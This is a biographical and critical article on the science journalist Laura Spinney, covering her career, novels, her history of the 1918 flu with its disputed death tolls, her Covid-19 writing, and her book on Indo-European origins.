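# Laura Spinney: science journalist, historian of the 1918 flu and novelist

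## Training, journalism and fiction

Laura Spinney (born 1971) is a British science journalist and author who lives in Paris. Her best-known books are *Pale Rider* (2017), a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic, and *Proto* (2025), on the origin and spread of the Indo-European languages, which include English, Spanish, Russian and Hindi. She has also written two novels, compiled an oral history of a Swiss city and translated a Swiss novel. She writes about science for newspapers and magazines, and a small part of this work is about artificial intelligence.

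### Education and career

Spinney comes from Yorkshire and graduated in 1993 from Durham University with a degree in natural sciences, a course in which students combine several sciences. One of her earliest traceable pieces is a 1998 paper for the British development charity Oxfam GB, *Biotechnology in Crops: Issues for the Developing World*. Genetically modified crops had only just reached the market and were already the subject of bitter political dispute in Britain.

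Her early journalism appeared in New Scientist, the Guardian and the Daily Telegraph, according to *Laura Spinney*, an author profile from 4th Estate, which published her second novel. She later also wrote for Nature, The Economist, National Geographic and the Observer. The Economist prints most of its articles without a byline, so her work there is harder to trace.

Spinney, in *About*, the biographical page of her own website, gives the dates and publishers of her books:

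| Year | Book | Publisher | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | *The Doctor* | Methuen | Novel |
| 2007 | *The Quick* | Fourth Estate | Novel |
| 2013 | *Rue Centrale* | Editions L'Age d'Homme | Oral history |
| 2017 | *Pale Rider* | Jonathan Cape | History |
| 2018 | *Derborence* | Skomlin | Translation of a novel by C. F. Ramuz |
| 2025 | *Proto* | William Collins (UK), Bloomsbury (US) | History of a language family |

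Other listings disagree with some of these years. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (2019), for example, dated *The Doctor* to 2003, *The Quick* to 2008 and *Rue Centrale* to 2012. A paperback of *The Quick* came out in March 2008, which explains that date. For the other two books, Spinney's own dates are more reliable, and the publisher confirms hers for *Rue Centrale*.

The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, a research centre in Berlin, hosted Spinney as journalist-in-residence from 1 April to 31 May 2019. Under this programme, which dates from 2013, the institute asks each visiting journalist to shadow one of its research projects, pursue a project of their own and give a workshop.

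The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science has published two different accounts of Spinney's project there. When she arrived, it announced a book on the resistance cell that operated out of the Musée de l'Homme, the anthropology museum in Paris, during the Second World War. It listed her interests as the fallibility of historical memory and how the concept of race took shape over the twentieth century. The list of past residents in the institute's *Journalists in Residence* instead gives her subject as the long search for patterns in history, and the mathematical historians who describe such patterns and use them to predict the future. That description fits cliodynamics, the attempt to find and test general patterns in history with mathematical models and large datasets.

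The second interest seems to have led to more published work. Nature published her *How pandemics shape social evolution* (2019) and *Panicking about societal collapse? Plunder the bookshelves* (2020) within a year of the residency. Her website lists no book about the museum's resistance cell, and her next book was *Proto*.

### Kinds of journalism

Spinney has filed some 250 pieces in *Journalism*, the archive section of her website, under subject labels such as archaeology, genetics, language and environment. She added ten between October 2025 and June 2026, including six labelled "history" and two labelled "technology". In 2024 alone, she wrote about the nests of stingless bees, a lawsuit against the company that owns Tinder, a Bronze Age settlement close to the front line in Ukraine, and a photographic archive from the world's first police crime laboratory, which opened in Lyon in 1910.

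A journalist who covers so many subjects mostly reports what other people have found and how they interpret it. How far Spinney's articles reflect her own views therefore depends a good deal on the kind of article.

Spinney has done much of her magazine work as reported features, in which a journalist interviews specialists, reads their papers, perhaps visits a site, and builds a narrative mostly from other people's claims. One example is *Searching for Doggerland* (Spinney, 2012), published in National Geographic in December 2012, about the land that once joined Britain to the continent and now lies under the North Sea. It begins with nineteenth-century Dutch fishermen who took up beam trawling, which drags weighted nets across the seabed, and found tusks and the bones of extinct animals among the sole and plaice. They threw back what they could not explain. The article then moves to the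 people who did try to explain it.

The line that introduces Spinney's feature attributes its main question, what happens to people when the sea takes their homeland, to archaeologists. It also calls the question "timely", but that judgement may not be Spinney's, because magazine editors often write such lines. A reader can fairly infer that she thought the subject deserved a long article. It is much harder to tell whether she sides with one archaeologist against another, because a feature writer doesn't have to reveal her own view. A feature is therefore weak evidence of her opinions, even when the people she quotes are emphatic.

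An opinion column is much better evidence of Spinney's own views. In *Covid vaccines deserve our trust*, published in the Guardian on 9 February 2022, Spinney (2022) discussed a report on the North American opioid crisis by a commission of Stanford University and the Lancet, a medical journal. The commission had found that such a crisis could happen again, and not only in North America. Spinney then turned to the conduct of Purdue Pharma, the opioid manufacturer at the centre of Patrick Radden Keefe's book *Empire of Pain*. She wrote that such practices "were and remain normal behaviour in the pharmaceutical industry" and in the agencies meant to regulate it. She may well have drawn this claim from the commission's findings, but she states it as her own. The full headline adds "but big pharma doesn't". Editors usually write headlines, though she has kept this one on her own site.

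*Audrey Tang* (Spinney, 2024) is an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister for New Scientist. Spinney chose the questions and supplied the background: in 2014, when the government's approval rating was below 10 per cent, students occupied legislative buildings over a trade deal with China, and three weeks later the dispute was settled on their terms. The views on democracy and technology are Tang's, and it would be a mistake to quote them as Spinney's because the byline is hers.

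Spinney also reviews books, which involves both reporting an author's case and judging it. In the Guardian in 2024 she described Dava Sobel's *The Elements of Marie Curie* as an "unabashedly feminist account" of the physicist's life, with the glass ceiling as one of its themes. Barnes & Noble reprints part of her verdict among the book's endorsements, where she calls it "short and well-paced" and says it makes a very famous life fresh again. Endorsements leave out any reservations a reviewer had. In another review that year, on the first histories of Covid-19, she wrote that most earlier books on the pandemic had been journalistic, and that they did an essential job but "lacked distance". She had by then published her own history of the 1918 flu, written about a century after it.

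She has also written obituaries, including *Obituary* (2024), about the primatologist Frans de Waal. It opens with an example from de Waal's research, an ambitious male chimpanzee tickling infants to win over their mothers, which Spinney jokingly compares to the behaviour of politicians in an election year.

Some of Spinney's pieces are harder to classify, such as those she wrote in 2021 and 2022 for "The big idea", a series in which each essay explores a proposal framed as a question. In one, she asked whether other species should have their own money, starting from the roughly 120,000 orangutans left in the wild and the $1bn that conservationists have spent on them since 2000 without halting the decline. In another, she asked whether education should leave the classroom behind, and began with her goddaughter watching lectures at double speed. A question as a title lets a writer explore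 an idea without committing to it. Her essays on science without theories (2022) and digital offspring (2026), the two that bear most on artificial intelligence, also have question titles, so readers have to look at individual sentences to tell what she asserts from what she is only exploring.

### Novels, oral history and translation

Spinney published fiction well before she published a history. *The Doctor* is set in the East End of London in 1939. A woman doctor treats people hurt in a riot between Communists and Fascists, including the mysterious Anna. Spinney writes in *Novels* that Anna starts the doctor on a journey that threatens her habits, relationships and trust in human nature. The authorities grow suspicious of the doctor's actions, and she ends up in prison. The doctor narrates in retrospect: "It was purely by accident that I had become a traitor."

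Fantastic Fiction's *The Doctor*, an entry in an online bibliography of novels, preserves favourable extracts from three reviews. Keiron Pim in Time Out found the book an engaging thriller that was also a historical novel and a meditation on fate, and admired its lyrical prose. Martyn Goff in the Jewish Chronicle commended its "remarkably authentic detail and atmosphere", and Simon Garfield in the Financial Times praised the narrator's distinctive voice. Extracts like these are used to sell books, so their lack of criticism means little, but the reviewers agree on period detail and voice as her strengths.

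*The Quick*, published six years later, is set in a hospital. Its title is an old word for the living, as in "the quick and the dead". A woman the staff call Patient DL has lain motionless for ten years in a small room at the end of a top-floor corridor, after massive brain damage. The narrator explains in the first paragraph that nothing has changed in that time, "no deterioration towards death nor stirring of life", and that the doctors expect nothing to change until DL dies or somebody ends her life.

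The narrator, Sarah Newman, is a doctor who must find out whether anything is left of her patient, DL. DL's family behaves oddly, her estranged husband visits late at night, and Newman is burdened by her own past. The bookseller Schweitzer Online's listing for the 224-page paperback describes *The Quick* as a ghostly tale. The novel also raises a real medical question, because a patient who cannot move or speak may still be able to see and hear, and a doctor cannot easily tell. Press reviews are hard to find, so the novel's reception is unclear.

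This novel is closer to her journalism than the other one. It would still be unwise to read either as a statement of her views on medicine or consciousness, because each has a narrator with troubles of her own.

Spinney's third book, *Rue Centrale*, returned to other people's words. It is an oral history of Lausanne, assembled from what people told her about their own lives, and it treats the city as a small-scale model of Europe. The page for the book on the website of its publisher, L'Age d'Homme, lists a publication date of 1 May 2013, 368 pages and 68 speakers, an average of just over five pages each. The speakers include bankers, prostitutes and illegal immigrants as well as "pillars of the community". Spinney met them in the street, in their bedrooms, on a barge and in the cathedral belfry. The book came out in both French and English. Spinney again chose the speakers and arranged what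 they said, but the hopes and fears are theirs. Few reviews seem to survive.

Spinney has lived in Switzerland as well as France, according to Penguin's *Laura Spinney* profile. Her other Swiss book is a translation of *Derborence*, a 1934 novel by Charles-Ferdinand Ramuz, who came from the French-speaking part of the country. The novel is based on a real disaster. On 23 September 1714, part of the Diablerets, a mountain in the Alps, broke away near Derborence and killed twenty people, of whom searchers recovered only one, according to *Charles-Ferdinand Ramuz*, an entry on The Modern Novel, a website about world fiction. Spinney's subtitle, *Where the devils came down*, refers to the devil in the mountain's name.

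In the novel, Antoine, a young herdsman married for two months, goes up to the summer pastures with an older man, Séraphin. The mountain falls, and the village presumes everyone there is dead. About two months later, a thin figure appears beyond the last house. According to Spinney's *Fiction in translation*, the villagers take him for a soul in limbo, and only his wife recognises him as her living husband. He has survived in a cavity under the rock. When he announces that he is going back for Séraphin, the villagers' doubts about him return. As in *The Quick*, the people around him have to decide whether someone they had counted as lost is still there.

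Spinney was not the first to translate the book into English. According to dpeck.info, a reader's website, Pantheon published Sarah Fisher Scott's version in 1947, and Ramuz kept writing changes in the margins of each reprint between 1936 and that year. The same reader considers repetition Ramuz's most powerful device, with a date or an hour recurring until it feels like fate. Such repetition can be lost in translation because it tends to be seen as a fault in English prose and removed. The lines of Spinney's version in anokatony.blog's *‘Derborence’ by Charles Ferdinand Ramuz (1933)* (2022) suggest that she kept it. When the villagers wonder about Antoine, "If he is flesh or ghost" comes between two other short clauses that also begin with "if" and express much the same doubt. The blogger gave the novella an A-minus, mostly for the story, and did not comment on the translation itself.

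## Pale Rider and her writing on pandemics

*Pale Rider* (2017) was Spinney's first work of history. Jonathan Cape had won the rights at auction two years earlier, and the book came out just before the centenary of the 1918 influenza pandemic. It combines explanations of science, like those in her earlier journalism, with accounts of individual lives, like those she had collected in *Rue Centrale*.

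### Argument and method

In *Pale Rider*, Spinney writes that the 1918 pandemic, commonly known as the Spanish flu, may have killed more people than both world wars together. She argues that it changed politics, medicine and the arts, yet most people think of it as a footnote to the First World War, if at all. Families remember their own dead, but there is no monument to its victims in London, Moscow or Washington.

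Spinney attributes this partly to timing. Most of the deaths occurred worldwide within thirteen weeks, between mid-September and mid-December 1918. A war is easier to recount because it has a front and a story that unfolds over years. Geography also mattered, because most earlier accounts dealt with Europe or North America. In Europe the war killed more people than the flu, six times as many in France and three times as many in Britain. On the other inhabited continents, Spinney writes, the flu killed more.

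Spinney modelled her narrative on an idea from Terence Ranger, a historian of Africa. Ranger had observed that women in southern Africa describe an important event by circling around it, adding memories and expectations each time, and thought this would suit the flu better than a linear narrative. Spinney therefore moves between the prehistory of the virus, the months of the pandemic, later laboratory work and portraits of particular places. *Exhuming the Flu* (2018), a review in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, highlights several of these places. In Rio de Janeiro, a carnival reveller called Jamanta drove a tramcar through the city at night to collect the dead. Mashed, a shrine city in Persia, had about 45,000 infected people and fewer than 100 hospital beds. In Odessa, people held "black weddings" in a cemetery to ward off the disease.

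Stories like these show how people understood what was happening to them, but not how typical they were. Spinney admits this in her introduction, where she says Odessa was surely not the only place to revive archaic rituals. She also warns that the narrator is "once again, European".

Spinney often uses later science to explain what people in 1918 could not. Most doctors then blamed a bacterium found in many, but not all, victims' lungs. Researchers recovered fragments of the virus that caused the flu in the 1990s, and in 2005 they reconstructed its full genetic code with the help of tissue from a mass grave in the Alaskan permafrost. The virus was good at evading interferon, part of the body's first line of defence. When the immune system finally responded, the inflammation could do more damage than the virus. Spinney connects this to a two-year-old girl who went into intensive care in Paris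 in 2011 with ordinary seasonal flu. Her doctor, Jean-Laurent Casanova, found a genetic defect that stopped her from making interferon.

### The three waves and where they began

The first wave, in the spring of 1918, was fairly mild. The second began in late August and caused most of the deaths, and a third followed in early 1919. Not every country had all three. Australia kept the second wave out with a quarantine but lifted it too soon, and about 12,000 Australians died in 1919.

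On 4 March 1918 Albert Gitchell, an army cook, went to the infirmary at Camp Funston, a military base in Kansas, with flu-like symptoms. His is the first officially recorded case, but he may not have been the first to catch the disease. Spain was almost certainly not the source. It was neutral in the war, and its newspapers reported the epidemic freely while censors elsewhere suppressed such news.

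Spinney weighs three places of origin:

- **Kansas.** Something that may have been flu broke out in January 1918 in the rural county Gitchell had recently left. He could have carried it into the army, which then took it to Europe.
- **Étaples, in northern France.** Doctors at a British army camp there described a "purulent bronchitis" in December 1916 that turned patients' faces a dusky blue, as the 1918 flu later did. Similar cases appeared in Rouen and in English barracks early in 1917.
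- **Shanxi, in northern China.** A respiratory epidemic struck in December 1917. Some doctors took it for pneumonic plague, and others have since wondered whether it was the first appearance of the flu. Chinese labourers whom the Allies recruited for war work could have carried it west.

All three theories depend on descriptions of symptoms, because nobody at the time could identify a virus. Supporters of the French theory also have to explain why such an infectious disease took more than a year to spread. Spinney does not choose among the three. She advises readers to be sceptical of any categorical statement about the source of a historic flu pandemic, and points out that Europeans have long been quick to blame China.

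### How many people died

By Spinney's figures, the 1918 flu infected 500 million people and killed 10 to 20 per cent of them, or 50 to 100 million. She describes 500 million as one person in three, but the world then had about 1.9 billion people, so it was closer to one in four.

The range comes from Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the Accounts*. They added up published figures for each country and region and got almost 49 million, well above earlier estimates of 21.5 million in the 1920s and about 30 million in 1991. They rounded this to 50 million and suggested that the true toll might be twice as high because so many deaths went unrecorded, but no count supports the upper figure. The death rate of 10 to 20 per cent seems to come from dividing this range by 500 million. If so, it is not an independent check on the total.

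India and China, with about two-fifths of the world's population between them, account for much of the uncertainty. British officials in India registered deaths but recorded flu under "fevers", together with malaria. Johnson and Mueller used a figure of 18.5 million deaths for India. A historian who wrote her doctorate on the subject gives 12 to 13 million in an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. In China, warlords controlled much of the country and no central authority collected health data. Johnson and Mueller gave a range of 4 to 9.5 million deaths there. They rejected a colleague's argument that China had largely escaped, which they said relied on a lack of evidence.

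A year after Spinney's book, Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018), in *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, estimated a much lower total of 17.4 million deaths. They used deaths from all causes, by age group, in thirteen countries, most of them in western Europe, and in British India. They compared the death rates of 1918 and 1919 with those in the years just before and after, and attributed the excess to the pandemic. They used a statistical model to remove the effects of war and of long-term trends in mortality.

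The result depends on which years count as normal, so they tried three versions. They discarded the highest estimate because it gave too many deaths among small children and old people, whereas the 1918 flu was unusual for killing young adults. They averaged the other two and applied the resulting rate to the whole world.

Spreeuwenberg and colleagues consider any total above 25 million unlikely, and they have good reasons to doubt the Indian figures. Deaths in India were above normal in every month of 1918 and 1919, not only at the flu's peak. Children under 15 had the highest relative mortality, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere. The researchers conclude that other causes, such as famine or other diseases, must have added to the toll.

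The estimate's weak point is its extrapolation from fourteen countries to the world. By Johnson and Mueller's figures, the flu killed people in sub-Saharan Africa at nearly five times the European rate. The average also seems to give India the same weight as each of the other thirteen countries, despite its size. Adding India raised the estimated rate for 1918 from 487 deaths per 100,000 people to 788, which implies about 4,700 per 100,000 in India, or some 11 million deaths that year. That would leave fewer than 4 million for the rest of the world, a rate less than half that of the other thirteen countries in the sample. Either a large part of India's excess deaths were unrelated to flu, or the global estimate of 17.4 million is too low.

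Chandra and Christensen (2019) challenged the estimate in a letter to the same journal. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues defended it in a reply, citing the variation in death rates between and within countries in other flu pandemics. Chandra had already argued that Asian death registers miss many deaths. In *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013), he used population counts for each prefecture instead and found a loss of about 2 million people, compared with between 257,000 and 481,000 deaths in the registers. Population can fall for reasons other than death, but if he is even roughly right, India was much less exceptional than the low estimate requires.

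A death toll of around 50 million therefore remains defensible, while 100 million is much harder to support. Spinney gave the full range in her book, but a review in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, put the dead "in the range of 100 million". By February 2020 Spinney herself was writing of an estimated 50 million.

### What the flu changed

Spinney makes large claims for the pandemic's effects. In her account, it affected the course of the First World War, arguably helped cause the Second, moved India towards independence and South Africa towards apartheid, and nearly started a civil war in Switzerland. She also credits it with helping bring about universal healthcare, and thinks it was probably one reason twentieth-century artists became so preoccupied with the failing body.

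Spinney says the words "arguably" and "probably" are indispensable when discussing the Spanish flu, because doctors in 1918 had no way to diagnose it. But a perfect test would not have settled most questions about the flu's effects on history. Even if every death certificate in India were accurate, historians would still have to work out how much the flu, rather than the war or British repression, strengthened the independence movement.

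The evidence is strongest for the flu's most direct effects. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues found a jump in deaths among people aged 15 to 59 in every country they studied, even Denmark, where the overall death rate hardly changed. The flu must therefore have left many orphans and killed many people of working age. The medical consequences are also fairly clear. After the bacterial explanation failed, researchers looked for something smaller, and in the 1930s they found the virus. The first mass vaccine followed in 1944.

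The political claims are plausible but much less certain. The one about India is the best supported, because the death toll there was enormous and the historian in The Conversation independently concluded that the disaster led to major changes in the country. The one about South Africa is harder to support, because the country had already passed a law reserving most of its land for whites in 1913, five years before the flu. Many delegates to the Paris peace conference fell ill, but nobody can show what they would have agreed to in good health. Spinney later wrote only that the flu "is said to have" interfered with the peace process.

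She is less careful when she sums up. She writes that the pandemic accelerated the pace of change in the first half of the century, and that this "isn't arguable". That claim is broader than her individual claims, several of which she hedges. She does mention in the same introduction that a future science of history might test such theories against large databases, an idea she went on to study in Berlin in 2019.

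### Reception

Reviewers liked the book, particularly the way she told the story. Gerard DeGroot wrote in The Times in May 2017, "I've seldom had so much fun reading about people dying." The Economist, for which Spinney has written, reviewed it the same week under the title "The deadliest disease in history". Miranda Seymour reviewed it for the Guardian in June, under a headline about the pandemic's "painful lessons". Nature's reviewer said the book set the bar very high for others on the subject, according to an extract on Spinney's website.

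David Heymann, an epidemiologist who had helped lead the international response to Sars, reviewed *Pale Rider* with Nabila Shaikh in "A Modern Plague", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They thought its main lesson was that public health needs anthropology as well as drugs and vaccines. One of their examples is the Spanish city of Zamora, where the bishop defied a ban on mass gatherings by calling people to church to pray. Zamora later recorded the highest death rate in Spain. The two reviewers did not examine how well supported Spinney's political claims are, and *The National*'s reviewer mostly repeated those claims.

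Translations soon followed, including *1918: Die Welt im Fieber* in German, *La Grande Tueuse* in French and *El jinete pálido* in Spanish. The French magazine Lire included the book in its selection for 2018.

### Covid-19

Covid-19 created a sudden demand for people who could talk about the 1918 flu. Spinney spoke on a New Statesman panel and on the Lancet's podcast, and wrote regularly about the new pandemic.

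*Coronavirus and the geopolitics of disease* (Spinney, 2020) appeared in the New Statesman on 19 February, three weeks before the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic. Spinney warned that it would be dangerous to assume the worst was over, since the 1918 flu had seemed to recede in June and come back far deadlier in August. She also argued for regulating China's live-animal markets instead of banning them, because Chinese people bought up to 60 per cent of their food there and a ban during the Sars outbreak had created a black market. She thought regulation was one of the measures that could have prevented much of the damage from Covid. That depends on the virus having come from the animal trade, which has since become bitterly disputed.

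Her view of border closures has held up less well. She agreed with the WHO's advice that restricting travel was counterproductive. Yet she also described Australia's 1918 quarantine as highly effective, and in 2020 Australia and New Zealand kept deaths low by closing their borders.

In *It takes a whole world to create a new virus, not just China*, a Guardian column published on 25 March 2020, Spinney argued that the global food economy, and not only Chinese eating habits, had made outbreaks of new viruses more likely. As China industrialised its farming, she wrote, small farmers lost their place in the livestock trade, and some began raising wild species closer to the forests where bats carry viruses.

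Two years later, Spinney (2022) returned to travel bans in *On pandemics and reciprocity*, which began with Tulio de Oliveira, a scientist in South Africa who had alerted the world to the Omicron variant in November 2021. Other countries responded by banning travel from South Africa. De Oliveira, who was already angry that rich nations were hoarding vaccines, asked, "Who will share early data again?" A country that expects to be punished for reporting a new variant has a reason to keep quiet, even if travel bans work, so this is a stronger objection than the one she made in 2020.

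By February 2024 she was reviewing the first histories of Covid. Spinney (2024), in *Journal of an American plague year*, praised the sociologist Eric Klinenberg for following seven New Yorkers through 2020 and linking their lives to events across the country, much as she had tried to do for 1918. She criticised him for relying on a single 2007 study that suggested the 1918 flu was mild in China. In her view, most of the evidence points the other way, and doctors there misdiagnosed and undercounted it, "probably on an enormous scale". She was less cautious about politics, writing that Klinenberg's portraits leave no doubt that Black Lives Matter owed its scale and impact to George Floyd's murder happening during the pandemic. Although seven life stories can make that believable, they cannot show how large the protests would have been in another year.

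## Proto and the origins of the Indo-European languages

In *Proto*, Spinney asks how one unwritten language gave rise to almost 500 modern ones, from Icelandic to Hindi. The book came out in Britain on 24 April 2025 and in the United States on 13 May. Spinney writes, "Almost every second person on Earth speaks Indo-European." The archaeologist J. P. Mallory also published a book on the subject that year, and New Books Network's *J. P. Mallory, "The Indo-Europeans Rediscovered"* gives a similar share, 45 per cent, for native speakers alone. It also gives their number as 2.6 billion, which is only about a third of the people now alive, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

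Linguists call the lost ancestor of the Indo-European languages Proto-Indo-European. People spoke it as a single language from about 4500 to 2500 BC, according to *Proto* (2025), a notice from Luxembourg's national library (BnL). In her book *Proto*, Spinney follows one branch of the family at a time and draws on linguists, archaeologists and geneticists. *Proto*, a review in Publishers Weekly, quotes the phrase "barbarians to each other" to describe how poorly these specialists understand one another.

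### Words, graves and DNA

In 1786 William Jones, a British judge in Calcutta, argued that Sanskrit resembled Greek and Latin too closely for the likeness to be an accident. Likeness alone is weak evidence because languages often borrow words from one another, so linguists look for differences that recur. Latin has *pater*, *piscis* and *pes* where English has "father", "fish" and "foot", so a *p* at the start of a Latin word regularly matches an *f* in English. Sanskrit and Greek also have a *p* in "father". The simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had one too, and that speakers of early Germanic, from which English descends, turned it into an *f*.

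Jacob Grimm, the collector of fairy tales, formulated this rule in 1822, according to *Talk Proto-Indo-European to me, darling*, a European Review of Books essay on Spinney's book. The rule also reveals later borrowings. English took "paternal" from Latin long after the change had ended, so the word still begins with a *p*.

Linguists have reconstructed between 1,000 and 2,000 words of Proto-Indo-European, and later evidence confirmed a prediction made with their method. In 1878 the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure worked out that the language must have had certain throat sounds that no descendant known at the time had preserved. After his death, scholars found such a sound in Hittite, a language of Bronze Age Anatolia, now Turkey.

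Comparing words can show which languages are related and roughly in what order they split, but not when or where. Some scholars have tried to work out dates and places from the vocabulary. German *Lachs* and Icelandic *lax* mean salmon, which once seemed to place the first speakers near the rivers of the Baltic, but *laks* meant any fish in Tocharian, an extinct language of north-western China. Words for wheels and axles are more useful because they occur in most branches of the family, and nobody had wheeled vehicles until some time after 4000 BC. Those branches therefore probably separated later than that.

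Archaeologists can date a grave from the carbon in the bones and follow a burial custom or a type of pot across a continent, but they cannot tell what language the dead person spoke unless somebody left writing. The oldest Indo-European texts, in Hittite and its close relatives, date from after 2000 BC. Pots also give a confusing picture of who was related to whom. Mallory told New Scientist (2022) that every new paper "produces as many new problems as solutions".

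Ancient DNA can show whether new pots and customs arrived with new people. Geneticists extract it from old bones and teeth, then model each person's ancestry as a mixture of earlier populations. In 2015 they found that people of the Corded Ware culture in Germany in the third millennium BC drew about 75 per cent of their ancestry from a population closely related to the Yamnaya, Bronze Age herders of the steppe. Observatory's online reference article *Who Were the Proto-Indo-Europeans?* points out that so much new ancestry requires a large migration.

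But DNA can trace people without showing what language they spoke. Hungarians are genetically similar to their neighbours, yet their language is not Indo-European. People who migrated together did not always share a language. The historian David Abulafia, reviewing Spinney's book in *Walk the Talk*, gives the example of the Vandals, a Germanic people who trekked from north-eastern Europe to Roman Tunisia. Alans, who spoke an Indo-Iranian language, travelled with the Vandals and at some point merged with them. A geneticist who had only their bones might well conclude that they all spoke the same language.

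### The steppe and Anatolia

The Lithuanian archaeologist Marija Gimbutas championed the steppe hypothesis, that the Indo-European languages spread from the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian seas. Under this hypothesis, the expansion would have begun no earlier than about 4500 BC and sped up with horse-based herding from about 3000 BC (Heggarty and colleagues, 2023, *Language trees with sampled ancestors support a hybrid model*).

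The Yamnaya fit this well. They appeared around 3300 BC, had wagons, and within three centuries had spread from Hungary to Kazakhstan. They buried their dead on their backs with the knees raised, on a floor of red ochre, and built mounds called kurgans over some of the graves. The American archaeologist David Anthony argued in a 2007 book that the Yamnaya spread the Indo-European languages. Nick Patterson, a Harvard geneticist, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the book "contained no genetics at all", but that his own results were completely compatible with it. That agreement is strong evidence for the hypothesis, because Anthony could not have fitted his argument to DNA that nobody had yet sequenced.

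The British archaeologist Colin Renfrew proposed a much earlier start. He argued that the first speakers were farmers in Anatolia who took their language to Greece, Italy and the western Mediterranean, starting between 7500 and 6500 BC. Farming is a good explanation for how a language could spread across a continent, since farmers can feed far more children than hunters can. Geneticists have also confirmed that Europe's first farmers descended from Anatolian ones.

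Renfrew's theory had another advantage in that earlier genetic studies had found no link between the Yamnaya and the people who spoke Hittite and its close relatives, the Anatolian languages, which were the first known branch to split off. The theory's main difficulty is the vocabulary for wheels. If the family began to break up by 6500 BC, it did so well over two thousand years before wheeled vehicles appeared. Renfrew's supporters reply that the separate languages could have borrowed such words later, or coined them from the same older roots.

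Heggarty and colleagues used statistics to estimate how long the Indo-European languages had been diverging, comparing related words across the family and using ancient written languages as dated reference points. Their estimate of about 8,100 years is too long for the steppe hypothesis, so they proposed a hybrid. In their model, the family began just south of the Caucasus mountains, one branch reached the steppe around 5000 BC, and its descendants spread into parts of Europe around 3000 BC.

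*Computational phylogeny of Indo-European*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes critics of this work who object to any assumption that a computed family tree automatically overrides the conclusions of traditional historical linguistics. Other linguists date the split of the Anatolian branch to between 4300 and 3500 BC, roughly two thousand years later than the hybrid model does. This gap between methods makes the model's date too uncertain to rule out a steppe origin by itself.

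### The 2025 DNA papers

Two papers that Nature published in February 2025 gave supporters of a steppe origin a better answer about Hittite. *The genetic origin of the Indo-Europeans* (Lazaridis, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed DNA from 435 people who lived between 6400 and 2000 BC, 367 of them for the first time. *A genomic history of the North Pontic Region* (Nikitin, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reported on 81 people from Ukraine and its surroundings. The 435 appear to include those 81, and the teams overlap, so the papers are parts of one project, not independent confirmations of each other.

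The main finding of Lazaridis and colleagues is that the Yamnaya got about four-fifths of their ancestry from a population that lived between the Caucasus and the lower Volga in the fifth millennium BC. Some of these people moved west and mixed with hunter-gatherers around the Dnieper and Don rivers. The Yamnaya descended from that mixture, which the researchers date to about 4000 BC. They began as a small group, with perhaps a few thousand people having children, and multiplied rapidly from some time between 3750 and 3350 BC.

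Other people from the same population went south. Lazaridis and colleagues found their ancestry in Bronze Age central Anatolia, where people spoke Hittite. The estimated share ranges from 11 to 34 per cent, depending on which sampled group stands in for the migrants. Most of the remaining ancestry came from Mesopotamia, and the researchers found no sign of ancestry from European farmers, so the migrants probably entered from the east and not through the Balkans. On this account, the languages of the Yamnaya and the Hittites had a common ancestor, which the researchers call Proto-Indo-Anatolian and place north of the Caucasus between 4400 and 4000 BC.

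This explains why geneticists had looked in vain for Yamnaya ancestry among the Hittites. But it depends on a link between genes and speech that nobody can confirm from skeletons, and the researchers call the language of the people they sampled "inherently unknowable". Nobody has found traces of Anatolian languages along most of the eastern route. The researchers suggest that a later culture, the Kura-Araxes, displaced the speakers of these languages after about 3000 BC. In Armenia, at least, the northern ancestry disappeared when that culture arrived.

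They also concede that DNA cannot identify who first spoke the ancestor of Proto-Indo-Anatolian. The people of the Caucasus and lower Volga had ancestors from both sides of the mountains, so an earlier origin to the south, as in the hybrid model, remains possible. The new evidence is much harder to reconcile with Renfrew's farming hypothesis.

### Mykhailivka

Spinney reported on one of the most important Yamnaya sites nine months before these papers came out. In *The roots of the Yamnaya*, Spinney (2024) described Mykhailivka, a village on the right bank of the Dnieper, dangerously close to the front line of Russia's war on Ukraine. Ukrainian archaeologists had excavated there seventy years earlier and discovered one of the oldest known Yamnaya settlements. The Economist published the article online on 5 May 2024, less than three weeks after Lazaridis and colleagues submitted their paper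 to Nature.

The site matters because DNA alone could not show where in the Dnieper–Don region the Yamnaya formed. At Mykhailivka, Nikitin and colleagues identified a person who died between 3635 and 3383 BC, before the great expansion, and whose ancestry matched that of later Yamnaya from Siberia to eastern Europe. People also lived at the site continuously through the transition to the Bronze Age. The researchers call Mykhailivka a likely epicentre of Yamnaya formation, which is reasonable but depends heavily on one skeleton. That person could have come from a place not yet excavated, and archaeologists can do little digging near a front line.

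Spinney's reporting gave her book a modern setting as well as a prehistoric one. She travelled across the steppe for it, according to New Books Network's summary of the book, *Laura Spinney, "Proto"*. The war affects the genetic research as well as the digging. More than 80 per cent of the people in the larger DNA study came from Russia, and the archaeologists who supplied the bones work on both sides of the front.

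### Where Spinney comes down

Spinney favours the steppe theory. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Proto*, she makes a case that the Yamnaya spoke Proto-Indo-European. She is less certain about what came before them. According to New Humanist's *Proto-Indo-European gave birth to a plethora of modern languages*, she treats the mystery as not quite resolved, and the steppe and Anatolian theories might both be correct.

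They can both be correct only in a loose sense. The reviewer refers to a 2022 proposal from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard that people from the mountains of Armenia migrated to both Anatolia and the Black Sea region around 5000 BC. That would put the oldest root of the family near Anatolia, while the Yamnaya would still have spread most of its branches. It would not support Renfrew's central claim that farmers brought Indo-European to Europe thousands of years before the Yamnaya existed. Much of the same team has since placed the common source north of the Caucasus.

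Some caution is still sensible. Mallory, who also favours the steppe, writes that "the game is far from over". The Washington Examiner's *In search of the Indo-Europeans*, a review of his book, mentions two gaps: how Tocharian reached China, and how Indo-European languages took over most of Iran and India. Geneticists have proposed routes for both, but a migration route does not explain why other people adopted the migrants' language.

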